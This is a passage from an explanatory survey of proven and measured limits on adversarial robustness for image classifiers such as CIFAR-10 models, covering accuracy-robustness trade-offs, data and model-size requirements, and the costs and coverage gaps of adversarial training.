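The human study suggested a ceiling of about 90% on robust accuracy, but it relied on three people's answers to images that had fooled one model. A proof can set a firmer limit because it can cover every possible classifier. Researchers have proved several limits since 2018, but each depends on assumptions about the data and applies to CIFAR-10 only if its photographs satisfy them.

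### A conflict between clean and robust accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which no classifier can have both very high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. Each input belongs to a class y, which is +1 or −1, and has one reliable feature and d weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

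Suppose p is 0.95, so the reliable feature gives the right class 95% of the time. Each weak feature has a mean of ηy and a standard deviation of 1, so with η = 0.03, one alone predicts the class barely better than chance. The average of 10,000 such features has a mean of 0.03 in the right direction and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can move that mean from 0.03 to −0.03. The average then gives the wrong class 99.9% of the time. The same attack only shrinks the reliable feature from 1 to 0.94, so its sign stays the same.

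Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

A count of 100 typical inputs shows why. The reliable feature is wrong on five of them. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes one mistake, so it gets at least four of those five right by following the weak features instead. After the attack, the other 95 inputs look like those five, with the reliable feature pointing one way and the weak features the other. The classifier again follows the weak features, which are now wrong, at least four-fifths of the time, so it gets at most 19 of the 95 right.

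The cap on robust accuracy rises quickly as clean accuracy falls. It is 76% for a classifier with 96% clean accuracy, while a classifier that ignores the weak features can have 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. For a simple linear classifier, Tsipras and colleagues proved that adversarial training finds this solution, while ordinary training gives less than 1% robust accuracy. The conflict between clean and robust accuracy comes from the task itself, so more data would not remove it.

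Nobody knows how to divide a photograph's information into reliable and weak features like these, so the formula gives no figure for CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues did find similar behaviour in linear classifiers for MNIST's handwritten digits. Ordinary training gave weight to many weakly informative pixels, and adversarial training gave them none.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, object that the two classes in this model overlap, whereas photographs of different classes are far apart compared with the usual perturbation budgets. Even if the model describes photographs, it mainly limits clean accuracy, so a developer who cares only about robust accuracy can give up the weak features without reducing it.

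### How many examples robust learning needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that a robust classifier can need many more training examples than an accurate one. In their main model, the points in each class are normally distributed around the class mean. The two means are θ and −θ, where θ has length √d, so its d values are typically about 1 in size. The noise in each value can be much larger, with a standard deviation σ that grows as the fourth root of d.

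Suppose d is 10,000, σ is 5 and every value of θ is +1 or −1. A learner can use a single example as a template and classify each new input by multiplying corresponding values and adding the products. For an input of the same class, the score averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550. The score therefore almost always has the right sign, even though the template is mostly noise.

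Because of this noise, the template's values have an average size of about 4.1, so an attacker who changes each input value by 0.25 can lower the score by about 10,200. That cancels the whole signal, and the classifier is right only about half the time. Averaging ten examples reduces the template's noise from 5 to 1.6, so the same attack lowers the score by only about 3,800 and the classifier is almost always right again.

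In general, the number of examples n needed for a robust classifier in this model lies between two bounds, where c and c′ are constants:

$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \;\le\; n \;\le\; c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

For a fixed perturbation budget that isn't too small, robust learning requires about ten times as many examples when inputs have 100 times as many values. With fewer examples than the lower bound, no learning method achieves robust accuracy noticeably better than guessing, although one example is enough for 99% clean accuracy.

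The result depends on the data. In a second model, every value is +1 or −1, and rounding each value to the nearer of the two removes any change smaller than 1. With this step, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning. Schmidt and colleagues suggest this explains why robustness is easier on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white. The pixels of CIFAR-10 photographs take many intermediate values, so rounding them would destroy information.

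The theorem's sample sizes can't be applied directly to photographs, because the signal and noise in its model don't correspond to pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, but the square root of that, about 55, isn't an estimate of how many times more photographs robust learning needs. Applied literally to 3,072 values, the theorem also implies that one training example is enough for budgets up to 0.034, slightly more than 8/255. This is clearly false for photographs, probably because the signal in each pixel is much weaker than in the model.

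The general prediction that robust accuracy requires more data has held up better. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, Schmidt and colleagues found that clean accuracy stopped improving with fewer training images than robust accuracy did. The later gains from added images fit the same pattern. The theorem concerns a shortage of data, which more data can fix, so it doesn't set a ceiling on robust accuracy.

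### Small errors in many dimensions

A geometric argument suggests that even a tiny error rate can leave almost every input vulnerable. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3.

One network made no errors on 20 million random test points. Yet an attack that moved points along the inner sphere found errors an average of only 0.18 from where the points started. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

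Gilmer and colleagues proved that such errors have to be close if any fixed share of the sphere is misclassified. If the classifier has accuracy p on the inner sphere and the points have n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal distribution function, as in randomised smoothing. Almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to any given equator. A cap that covers 1% of the surface therefore extends nearly to its equator, and most points are a short distance away from it. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

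With 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% puts the limit at about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in ten million raises the limit only to 0.23. The networks' measured distances were close to the limit for their error rates, so a different design with the same error rate could have done only slightly better.

The limit disappears if the classifier makes no errors. A perfect classifier for the spheres only needs to check whether a point is more than 1.15 from the centre. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simple network to classify the spheres perfectly with unlimited training examples, but the same design trained on a million still had adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) claims that a modest amount of data is enough to build a nearly perfect robust classifier for the same task.

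Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the geometric argument to images, which they treat as points in a cube because each pixel value lies between 0 and 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. For l2 attacks, the share of that class's images that are either misclassified or open to attack is at least

$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

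U_c is the class's highest density anywhere in the cube. It is 1 if the class is spread evenly, and its images would then look like television static. With the CIFAR-10 l2 budget of 0.5, at least 93% of these images would be misclassified or vulnerable.

Photographs are far less spread out. At this budget, the formula gives no information once U_c exceeds about 15. If the images in a class used only half the range of each of their 3,072 values, U_c would be at least 2³⁰⁷². Neighbouring pixels in photographs are also strongly correlated, which makes the density even higher.

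For l-infinity attacks of 8/255, the formula fails even for static, because it gives a negative share, about −4. A tighter version gives 53% for a classifier that assigns half the cube to the class, but that classifier would misclassify half of the static images without any attack. Better mathematics can't raise the 53% by much, because a classifier that splits the cube at 0.5 on a single pixel value has only about 3% of the cube on the correct side but within 8/255 of the boundary.

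Shafahi and colleagues also found that having more pixels doesn't by itself make robustness harder. They enlarged MNIST digits to 56 by 56 pixels, about as many values as in a CIFAR-10 image. After adversarial training, the network for the enlarged digits was far more robust than the one for CIFAR-10. They attribute the difference to the variety of the CIFAR-10 photographs, which could mean that the maximum robustness is lower for CIFAR-10, but they say that nobody can calculate this maximum because the exact distribution of the images can't be known.

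### Measuring concentration on real images

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, tried to estimate the geometric limit from the images themselves. If a classifier must make errors on a share α of all images, the least harmful arrangement puts those errors where few other images are within reach. The limit is therefore

$$h(\alpha,\varepsilon) = \inf\{\,\mu(E_\varepsilon) : \mu(E)\ge\alpha\,\}$$

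Here E is a possible region of errors, E_ε is E plus every image within the perturbation budget of it, and μ is the share of images that a region contains. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 500 of 10,000 images. If the best-placed error region of that size has only 200 other images within the budget, the classifier could have a robust error as low as 7%. If every possible region of that size has at least 5,000 other images within the budget, no classifier with the same clean error can have a robust error below 55%.

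Mahloujifar and colleagues searched among simple shapes because nobody can check every possible error region. For l-infinity attacks, they covered most of the images with boxes and treated everything outside them as the error region. They proved that their estimate of the limit approaches the true value as the number of images and the complexity of the shapes increase together. In most settings, the best robust models of the time had much higher robust error than the estimated limit, so concentration alone could not explain why those models failed.

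Gilmer and colleagues had found a similar gap on MNIST. They constructed an error region that contained 1% of the digits but was, on average, an l2 distance of 6.59 from a random digit. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to an error was only 1.3.

These error regions need not resemble a trained classifier's mistakes, so *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) restricts the search to regions where the labels are sufficiently uncertain. Searching fewer regions can only make the estimated limit stricter, and may make it more realistic.

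Mahloujifar and colleagues also define an error differently from RobustBench. They compare the classifier's answer with the true class of the altered image, while RobustBench always uses the original label.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) derives a limit on robustness from conflicts between images, without assumptions about the shape of the errors. Two images of different classes conflict if an attacker could turn both into the same third image. The classifier has to give that third image a single label, so it can be robust on at most one of the two originals. If a set of ten cats and ten dogs contains three conflicting pairs that share no images, every classifier fails on at least three of the 20 images, and robust accuracy can't exceed 85%.

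Later work extended this method from two classes to many. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) describes one approach that represents the conflicts as a hypergraph, in which one link can join more than two images. But the method can produce a limit only if conflicts exist. Yang and colleagues report that studies using optimal transport on standard datasets found a minimum robust error of zero at typical budgets.

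### Photographs of different classes are far apart

Yang and colleagues measured the distance from each training and test image to the nearest training image of another class. The table gives the smallest distances, where distance is the largest difference in any single pixel value.

| Dataset | Closest two training images | Closest test and training image | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
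| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

Restricted ImageNet uses only some of ImageNet's classes. The figures for it and SVHN leave out a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

Two images of different classes conflict under an l-infinity attack only if the distance between them is at most twice the attack budget. At the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, that is 16 brightness levels, but the closest two training images of different classes differ by about 54. The budget would have to reach about 27/255 before any two of them conflicted.

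Yang and colleagues then proved that a perfectly robust classifier exists whenever every pair of classes is at least twice the budget apart. It gives an image the label of the nearest class:

$$g(x) = \arg\min_i\ \mathrm{dist}\big(x,\,\mathcal{X}^{(i)}\big)$$

where 𝒳⁽ⁱ⁾ is the set of all images in class i. After an attack of 0.031, a CIFAR-10 training photograph of a cat is still within 0.031 of the cat class. Its distance from every photograph of another class is at least 0.212 − 0.031, or 0.181, so the classifier still answers "cat".

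The distance between classes proves that a robust classifier exists for the 50,000 training photographs, and the test measurements make one very likely for the test set too. This guarantee is weak because the classifier has to know every image in advance. Any two different photographs are likely to differ a lot in at least one of their 3,072 values, so if the CIFAR-10 photographs had random labels, the classes would probably still be far enough apart, except for near-duplicates. A robust classifier of those labels would then exist, but it would be useless on new photographs.

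Yang and colleagues blame existing training methods for the gap between this theorem and real networks, especially because networks trained with them perform poorly on new images. Their PGD-trained network had 43.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images under a ten-step attack, about 50 points lower than on training images. In their tests, dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units during training, raised the robust accuracy of a TRADES network from 48.6% to 52.3% but slightly lowered that of the PGD-trained network. Both results fit the evidence of robust overfitting.

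### Why people can still find attacked images mislabelled

The separation of the classes doesn't contradict the human study, in which people thought that some attacked horses looked like dogs. Yang and colleagues compared photographs with each other, and an attacked image doesn't have to be close to any real photograph of its new class.

The figures in "A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness" imply that a CIFAR-10 test photograph attacked with a budget of 8/255 still differs from every training photograph of another class by at least 48 brightness levels in some pixel value. People may still see another class in it, such as a dog, because they respond to shapes and textures rather than to the largest difference in a single pixel value.

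The classifier in the proof would label that image "horse" because the image is near a stored photograph of a horse. It would score 100% on the benchmark and disagree with any person who saw a dog. The human study therefore suggests a ceiling for classifiers that judge images as people do, but it doesn't set a mathematical limit on the benchmark score.

There could still be a mathematical ceiling on robustness for new photographs. A real photograph of a dog could look almost the same as the attacked photograph of the horse, and no classifier could then be robust on both the dog and horse photographs. Yang and colleagues found no such pairs in their comparisons, but some may exist among all the photographs that could have been in the dataset.

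### Limits from overlapping classes

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) uses overlap between classes to explain why certified accuracy is so much lower than clean accuracy. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve on unaltered inputs. It is above zero if some inputs could belong to more than one class, such as a blurred photograph that could show a cat or a dog.

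Requiring robustness can raise the minimum error even if the Bayes error is zero. Suppose cats are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on a line and dogs between 1 and 2. A classifier that splits them at 1 makes no errors. If an attacker can move each input by 0.1, the cats above 0.9 and the dogs below 1.1 become vulnerable, which is 10% of all inputs. Moving the split to 1.1 protects all the cats but exposes the dogs up to 1.2, so the total is still 10%. If a gap of 0.2 separated the classes, a split in the middle would be perfectly robust.

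*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) describes calculating the limit for real data by blurring the distribution of inputs over all the changes the attacker can make. The minimum error of a robust classifier is the Bayes error of the blurred distribution plus a further term. This kind of limit applies to every training method, and it applies directly to certified accuracy because it limits true robustness.

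Nobody knows the distribution of real photographs. In the CIFAR-10 training set, photographs from different classes are at least 54/255 apart, so changing each pixel value by up to 8/255 can't make the classes overlap. Any limit on robust accuracy below 100% therefore depends on an estimate of how uncertain the labels are or of what lies between the known photographs, and it can be no more reliable than that estimate.

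*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) separates the error due to overlap from the error due to having too little data. Its error bound has a statistical part, which shrinks as the training set grows, and an adversarial part, which depends on the attack's size. In the worst case, the adversarial part remains even when the distribution is known exactly. Above a certain attack size, it dominates, and more data barely reduces the error. The worst case includes distributions where classes meet without a gap, like the cats and dogs on the line. It isn't known whether photographs resemble these distributions.

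### The universal law of robustness

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves that a model needs many more weights to fit its training data smoothly than to fit it at all. The paper measures smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the model's output can change as its input changes. When this constant is low, a small attack can't change the output much.

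Suppose a model f has N weights and is trained on n examples with d values each. With high probability, their theorem gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 \le \sigma^2-\gamma \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\ge\;\tilde{\Omega}\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{N}}\right)$$

The symbol Ω̃ omits constant and logarithmic factors, σ² is the amount of noise in the labels, and γ is how far the training error falls below that noise level. To keep the Lipschitz constant low, N must be about as large as nd.

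The proof starts with a single smooth function chosen independently of the data. When the input dimension d is high, the function's output is nearly constant over most inputs, so the chance that it matches n random labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²), where L is its Lipschitz constant. A model with N weights can represent roughly e^N meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to fit the labels only if N is at least about nd/L².

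For CIFAR-10's original photographs, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. The table shows the square root in the law for networks of several sizes. A lower value means the law permits a smoother fit.

| WideResNet | Weights | √(nd/N) |
|---|---|---|
| smallest in the scaling-law study | 6 million | 5.1 |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 79 million | 1.4 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 0.8 |
| WideResNet-94-16 (RobustBench record) | 366 million | 0.6 |

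By this count, the largest networks already have enough weights. The required number could be much lower, because photographs vary in far fewer ways than their 3,072 values allow. But if the 300 million generated images used to train the record network count as training examples, nd rises to about 920 billion, roughly 2,500 times the number of weights in that network.

The law applies only to models whose average squared error on the training data is below the noise level, σ². Suppose the labels are +1 and −1 and a random 5% of them are wrong. The best possible prediction is then +0.9 or −0.9, and its average squared error is 0.19, which is σ². A model that makes these predictions may be small and smooth. To get its training error below 0.19, a model has to memorise some of the wrong labels, and the law then restricts it.

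Networks that overfit the 50,000 photographs may be in this position. The record network probably isn't, because it saw each generated image only about one and a half times on average and so had little chance to memorise it. Bubeck and Sellke note that early stopping could avoid the law's conclusion, and they cite experiments by Rice and colleagues as support.

The exact constants make the theorem even less applicable to CIFAR-10. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) proves a version with a factor of 1/512 in front of the bound and a minimum number of examples:

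$$n\gamma^2 \ge 2^{12}\log(16/\delta)$$

where δ is the probability that the result fails. With 50,000 examples, γ must be at least 0.48 even if δ is close to 1, and γ can't exceed the label noise σ². In a two-class task, that would mean about 14% of the labels were wrong. CIFAR-10's labels can't be that noisy, because ordinary classifiers predict more than 96% of the test labels correctly. The proven theorem therefore doesn't cover the original CIFAR-10 training set, although the same relationship between size and smoothness might hold there.

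The theorem's other assumptions also match practice imperfectly. It covers l2 changes and models that predict a single number, although Bubeck and Sellke expect something similar for l-infinity. It also assumes that the data distribution satisfies isoperimetry, meaning that smooth functions of the data stay close to their average, or is a mixture of distributions that each satisfy it. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes that assumption and one other, and the 2026 extensions cover models with several outputs, such as image classifiers.

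Bubeck and Sellke compare their law with real networks but call the comparison highly speculative. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues found that robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached 95% at about 3 million. If the digits vary in 15 to 150 independent ways, the law predicts that a robust network needs 1 to 10 million weights, which roughly matches those results.

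"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" estimated that a good robust model for ImageNet would need 10 to 100 billion weights, far more than any network trained robustly at the time. That estimate assumed 14 million training images. With the 1.28 million in the standard training set, it falls to about 1 to 10 billion. The AdvXL network that later reported 71.0% robust accuracy has about a billion weights, at the bottom of that range, but it trained on a much larger collection of images, so its result is a poor test of the law.

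### Robust classifiers that are too hard to find

Even if a robust classifier exists and there is enough data, learning it might take too much computation. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) constructed a task with a robust classifier that no efficient algorithm can learn if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. The classifier tolerates changes about as large as the inputs themselves. Some of the same researchers had earlier shown a similar difficulty, but only for a restricted family of algorithms.

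Cryptography can produce such a task. A pseudo-random generator turns a short secret key into a much longer string of bits that no efficient algorithm can tell apart from random bits. In a simplified example, one class contains 3,000-bit strings generated from 100-bit keys, and the other contains truly random strings of the same length. A random string almost certainly differs from every generated string in more than a third of its bits, so the classes are far apart. But recognising a generated string could require trying all 2¹⁰⁰ keys.

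Now suppose each string also has a faint mark that reveals its class. An ordinary classifier can easily learn the mark and achieve high clean accuracy. But an attacker can erase the mark with a small change, so no efficient learner can achieve robust accuracy.

Classifying photographs robustly is unlikely to be this hard, since nothing suggests that the classes of CIFAR-10 depend on a cryptographic secret. People also recognised 64% of the attacked images that had fooled the record model, so human brains can do much of the task with limited time and energy. This doesn't prove that a network can learn to do the same from 50,000 small photographs.

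### Which limits apply to CIFAR-10 at 8/255

None of these proofs shows that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 must stay below 100%. The need for data is the limit most likely to matter in practice, because experiments also show a data shortage, although the theorem can't predict its size. Network size may matter too, but the universal law doesn't establish how large a network has to be.

A true ceiling would most likely come from overlap between classes in the wider population of photographs, meaning real photographs of different classes that differ by no more than 16 brightness levels in any pixel value. Researchers could look for such pairs in much larger collections, although failing to find any would not prove that none exist. The human study gives only a rough idea of how common they might be. It found about 284 attacked images (under 3% of the test set) that looked like another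 class, but it didn't test whether any of them resembled a real photograph.

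## What the robustness record costs and what it does not cover

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and it takes much more computation than ordinary training. Tsipras and colleagues proved that clean and robust accuracy can conflict on some tasks, but the size of the loss on photographs has to be measured. A robustness record also covers only one type of attack, and it averages over all classes.

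### Lost clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report a model's clean and robust accuracy, but not the accuracy of a similar model trained normally. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel added that comparison for the 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench rankings. The table shows how many percentage points lower the robust models' clean accuracy is, on average, than each of several baselines.

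| Benchmark | Robust models | Best ordinary model | Median ordinary model | Same or similar architecture | Same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Bunzel also compared each robust model with the best ordinary model available in its year of publication. This made almost no difference, because ordinary models had nearly reached their current best accuracy on CIFAR by 2020.

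The best ordinary models often have better architectures, so comparing robust models with them overstates how much adversarial training itself reduces clean accuracy. Matching the architecture is fairer, but Bunzel found the accuracy of an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture in only 90 cases, and used a related network for another 94. The WideResNet-70-16, for example, is matched with a WideResNet-40-8 that has 95.34% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. An ordinary WideResNet-70-16 would probably score higher, since VanillaBench lists 96.00% for the WideResNet-28-10, which is also much smaller. The *Better Diffusion Models* network, with 93.25%, is 2.1 points below its approximate match and 6.3 points below the best ordinary model.

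Even an exact match doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the training recipes and images differ. RobustBench's own undefended WideResNet-28-10 has 94.78% clean accuracy, more than a percentage point below the figure in VanillaBench. Many robust networks also trained on extra photographs or millions of generated images. Carmon and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison by training networks both ways on the same photographs and guessed labels. Clean accuracy was 96.4% with ordinary training and 89.69% with adversarial training, a loss of 6.7 points.

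The averages include many old models, and the most robust models tend to lose less clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with l-infinity attacks, the ten most robust models trail the best ordinary model by an average of 5.9 points, compared with 12.0 for all 98 models. On CIFAR-100, the top ten still trail by 21.2 points.

Bunzel ranks models by AutoAttack accuracy alone, which puts a MeanSparse model first on all four benchmarks. None of these models leads RobustBench's own ranking, which takes later attacks into account. The choice of ranking hardly affects the gaps in clean accuracy, because MeanSparse barely changes how a network classifies unaltered images.

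### Mixing a robust and an ordinary classifier

Some ensembles recover part of the lost clean accuracy by averaging the predictions of an ordinary classifier and a robust one:

$$p_i(x) = (1-\alpha)\,g_i(x) + \alpha\,h_i(x)$$

Here g_i and h_i are the probabilities that the ordinary and robust classifiers, respectively, assign to class i. The weight α is at least 0.5 because, with a smaller weight, the ordinary classifier could determine the answer alone, and an attacker can easily fool that classifier.

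Suppose α is 0.6 and the ordinary classifier gives "dog" a probability of 100%. The robust classifier can change the answer only if it gives another class a probability at least 0.4/0.6, or 67 percentage points, higher than it gives "dog". If it gives "cat" 85% and "dog" 5%, the gap is 80 points and the answer becomes "cat". If it gives "cat" 45% and "dog" 30%, the gap is only 15 points and the answer stays "dog".

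This works because robust classifiers are usually more confident when they are right. In *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023) measured the gap in confidence between the top two classes in a robust ResNet-18. The gap averaged 77 points when the network was right under AutoAttack, but 43 points when it was wrong on an unaltered image. The ordinary classifier can therefore correct many of the robust one's mistakes on clean images without often overriding its predictions under attack.

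Adaptive smoothing uses a third network to choose α for each image. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps α fixed and applies a transformation with only three parameters to the robust classifier's scores, making confident predictions more confident and uncertain ones less confident. The table compares both methods with a single robust network on CIFAR-10. Both mixed models combine a ResNet-152 with a robust WideResNet-70-16.

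| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *Better Diffusion Models*, WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Adaptive smoothing | 95.23% | 68.06% |
| MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% |

MixedNUTS makes 29% fewer mistakes on unaltered images than the single network, but its robust accuracy is about one point lower. Adaptive smoothing loses 2.6 points of robust accuracy to reach almost the same clean accuracy as MixedNUTS. Its clean accuracy of 95.23% is the highest of any robust model in VanillaBench's main CIFAR-10 ranking, compared with 99.50% for the best ordinary model.

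On CIFAR-100, adaptive smoothing has 85.21% clean accuracy and 38.72% robust accuracy, while the top model on RobustBench has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy. A developer who expects few attacks may accept losing about four points of robust accuracy to gain about ten points of clean accuracy.

Mixing also requires running two large networks on every image. With adaptive smoothing, an attacker can try to fool the network that chooses α. Bai, Anderson and colleagues tested such attacks but found only that the network resists the types of attack it was trained on.

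### Attacks measured by another norm

A model trained against l-infinity attacks is partly robust to other attacks, but how robust it is depends heavily on the model. Singh and colleagues trained ImageNet models against l-infinity changes of up to 4/255 and also tested them with AutoAttack under an l2 budget of 2 and an l1 budget of 75. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values.

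| Network | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, from earlier work | 65.88% | 33.18% | 18.88% | 3.82% |
| small ConvNeXt, patches | 72.40% | 48.60% | 38.02% | 14.88% |
| small ConvNeXt, convolutional stem | 72.72% | 49.46% | 48.42% | 24.52% |
| large ConvNeXt, convolutional stem | 75.90% | 56.14% | 49.12% | 23.34% |
| large vision transformer, convolutional stem | 76.30% | 54.66% | 56.30% | 32.06% |

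Replacing the first layer of the small ConvNeXt added less than one point against l-infinity attacks but about ten points against each of the other two attack types. Two models with nearly the same score on the leaderboard can therefore differ widely in robustness to attacks it doesn't test. The large transformer trails the large ConvNeXt under l-infinity attacks but beats it by 7 to 9 points under the other two.

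An l1 attack can concentrate its changes on a few pixels and move those pixels across the whole brightness range, and l-infinity training never includes such changes. The l1 and l2 attacks do not succeed by making larger changes overall. Changing each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel image by 4/255 gives an l1 length of about 2,360, more than 30 times the l1 budget.

The attack budget matters as much as the norm. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) reports 57.30% accuracy under l2 attacks for a ResNet-50 trained against l-infinity attacks on ImageNet. That is three times the figure in the table, but the l2 budget was only 0.25, an eighth of Singh's.

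### Larger budgets

Robustness also falls quickly when the attacker exceeds the budget used in training. Singh and colleagues tested their large ConvNeXt, trained at 4/255, against a range of l-infinity budgets:

| Budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 75.9% |
| 2/255 | 66.9% |
| 4/255 | 56.1% |
| 6/255 | 43.8% |
| 8/255 | 30.4% |

Another 25 epochs of training at 8/255 raised accuracy at that budget to only 33.2% and lowered clean accuracy to 71.7%. So most of the accuracy lost at 8/255 comes from the stronger attack rather than from training at the wrong budget.

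*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) tries to make a single network robust at many attack budgets. Its training method draws a budget at random, and a setting controls how often it uses unaltered images. If unaltered images have a weight of 2 and eight attack budgets have a weight of 1 each, a fifth of the draws are unaltered.

### Training against several attack types

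A developer can also train a network on more than one type of attack. Wang, Mo and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-32-10, using an l-infinity budget of 8/255 and an l2 budget of about 0.5. Their own method trains one copy of the network for each type of attack, regularly averages the copies' weights, and restarts every copy from the average.

| Training | Clean | l-infinity | l2 |
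|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 87.32% | 46.11% | 53.97% |
| average of both losses | 87.55% | 45.62% | 63.01% |
| MSD, which combines the attacks at each step | 86.27% | 46.65% | 67.12% |
| *Generalist++*, one copy per attack | 88.10% | 53.29% | 68.07% |

Adding l2 attacks raised l2 robustness by 9 to 14 points and worsened other results little or not at all. The l-infinity result for *Generalist++* is less impressive than it looks because the baseline is weak. Rice and colleagues got 53.42% from ordinary PGD training with early stopping, although their network was wider. *Generalist++* also averages the network's weights over time, which is known to help on its own.

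The paper averages the two robust accuracies, which gives 60.68% for its best model. An attacker who can choose the norm will push accuracy below this average. *S2O* (2026) uses a stricter measure, union accuracy, which counts an image only if the network resists every type of attack on it. For the best *Generalist++* model, union accuracy depends on how much the two sets of robust images overlap. It is at most 53.29%, the lower of the two individual scores, and at least 33.26%, because both sets lie within the 88.10% of images that the network classifies correctly without an attack.

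Including l1 attacks in training may reduce clean accuracy further. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) tests two PreActResNet-18 networks. The one trained for l1 robustness classifies 87.06% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and the one trained against l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks classifies 81.74% correctly. Different groups trained the two networks, and differences in their methods may explain part of that gap.

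Each additional attack also takes computation. A ten-step attack accounts for about 20 of the 27 units in a TRADES update, so running a second one on every batch would bring the total to at least 47. Choosing one attack type at random for each batch avoids the extra computation. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) instead compares three optimisers to look for improvements in training against several norms.

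### Shifts, patches and unforeseen attacks

Many harmless-looking changes fall outside all of these budgets. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel leaves it looking the same, but a value at the edge between a dark object and a bright background may change by 200 brightness levels, 25 times the CIFAR-10 budget. A sticker covering 5 by 5 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image affects only 75 of its 3,072 values, but it can change each of them by the full brightness range. The l2 length of the total change can reach 8.7, more than 17 times the usual l2 budget.

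RobustBench's l-infinity and l2 scores do not show whether a model can withstand shifts, rotations or patches. Singh and colleagues note that adversarially trained models are typically vulnerable to attacks that were not used in training. In their results, this vulnerability varies too much between models to be predicted from the l-infinity score.

Mixing may also help against attacks that differ from those used in training. Bai, Anderson and colleagues report that when another group tested adaptive smoothing against such attacks, it was more robust than its own robust component and set a new record in that group's comparison.

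### Weak classes behind a strong average

A model can have high average robust accuracy and still do badly on one class. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images in each of its ten classes, and the record model classifies 7,371 of the 10,000 correctly under attack, or 73.71%. If it got 780 right in each of nine classes, it would have only 351 right in the tenth, a robust accuracy of 35.1% on that class.

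These class scores are invented, because RobustBench publishes only averages. Real models are probably somewhat uneven across classes, since a small change can turn a horse into something like a dog more easily than into a truck. A developer who cares about one class would have to rerun the attack and count the results by class.

On ImageNet, even per-class scores would be of little use with the standard sample of 5,000 images. It contains an average of five images per class, so a single image changes a class's score by about 20 points.

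### Training cost and one-step attacks

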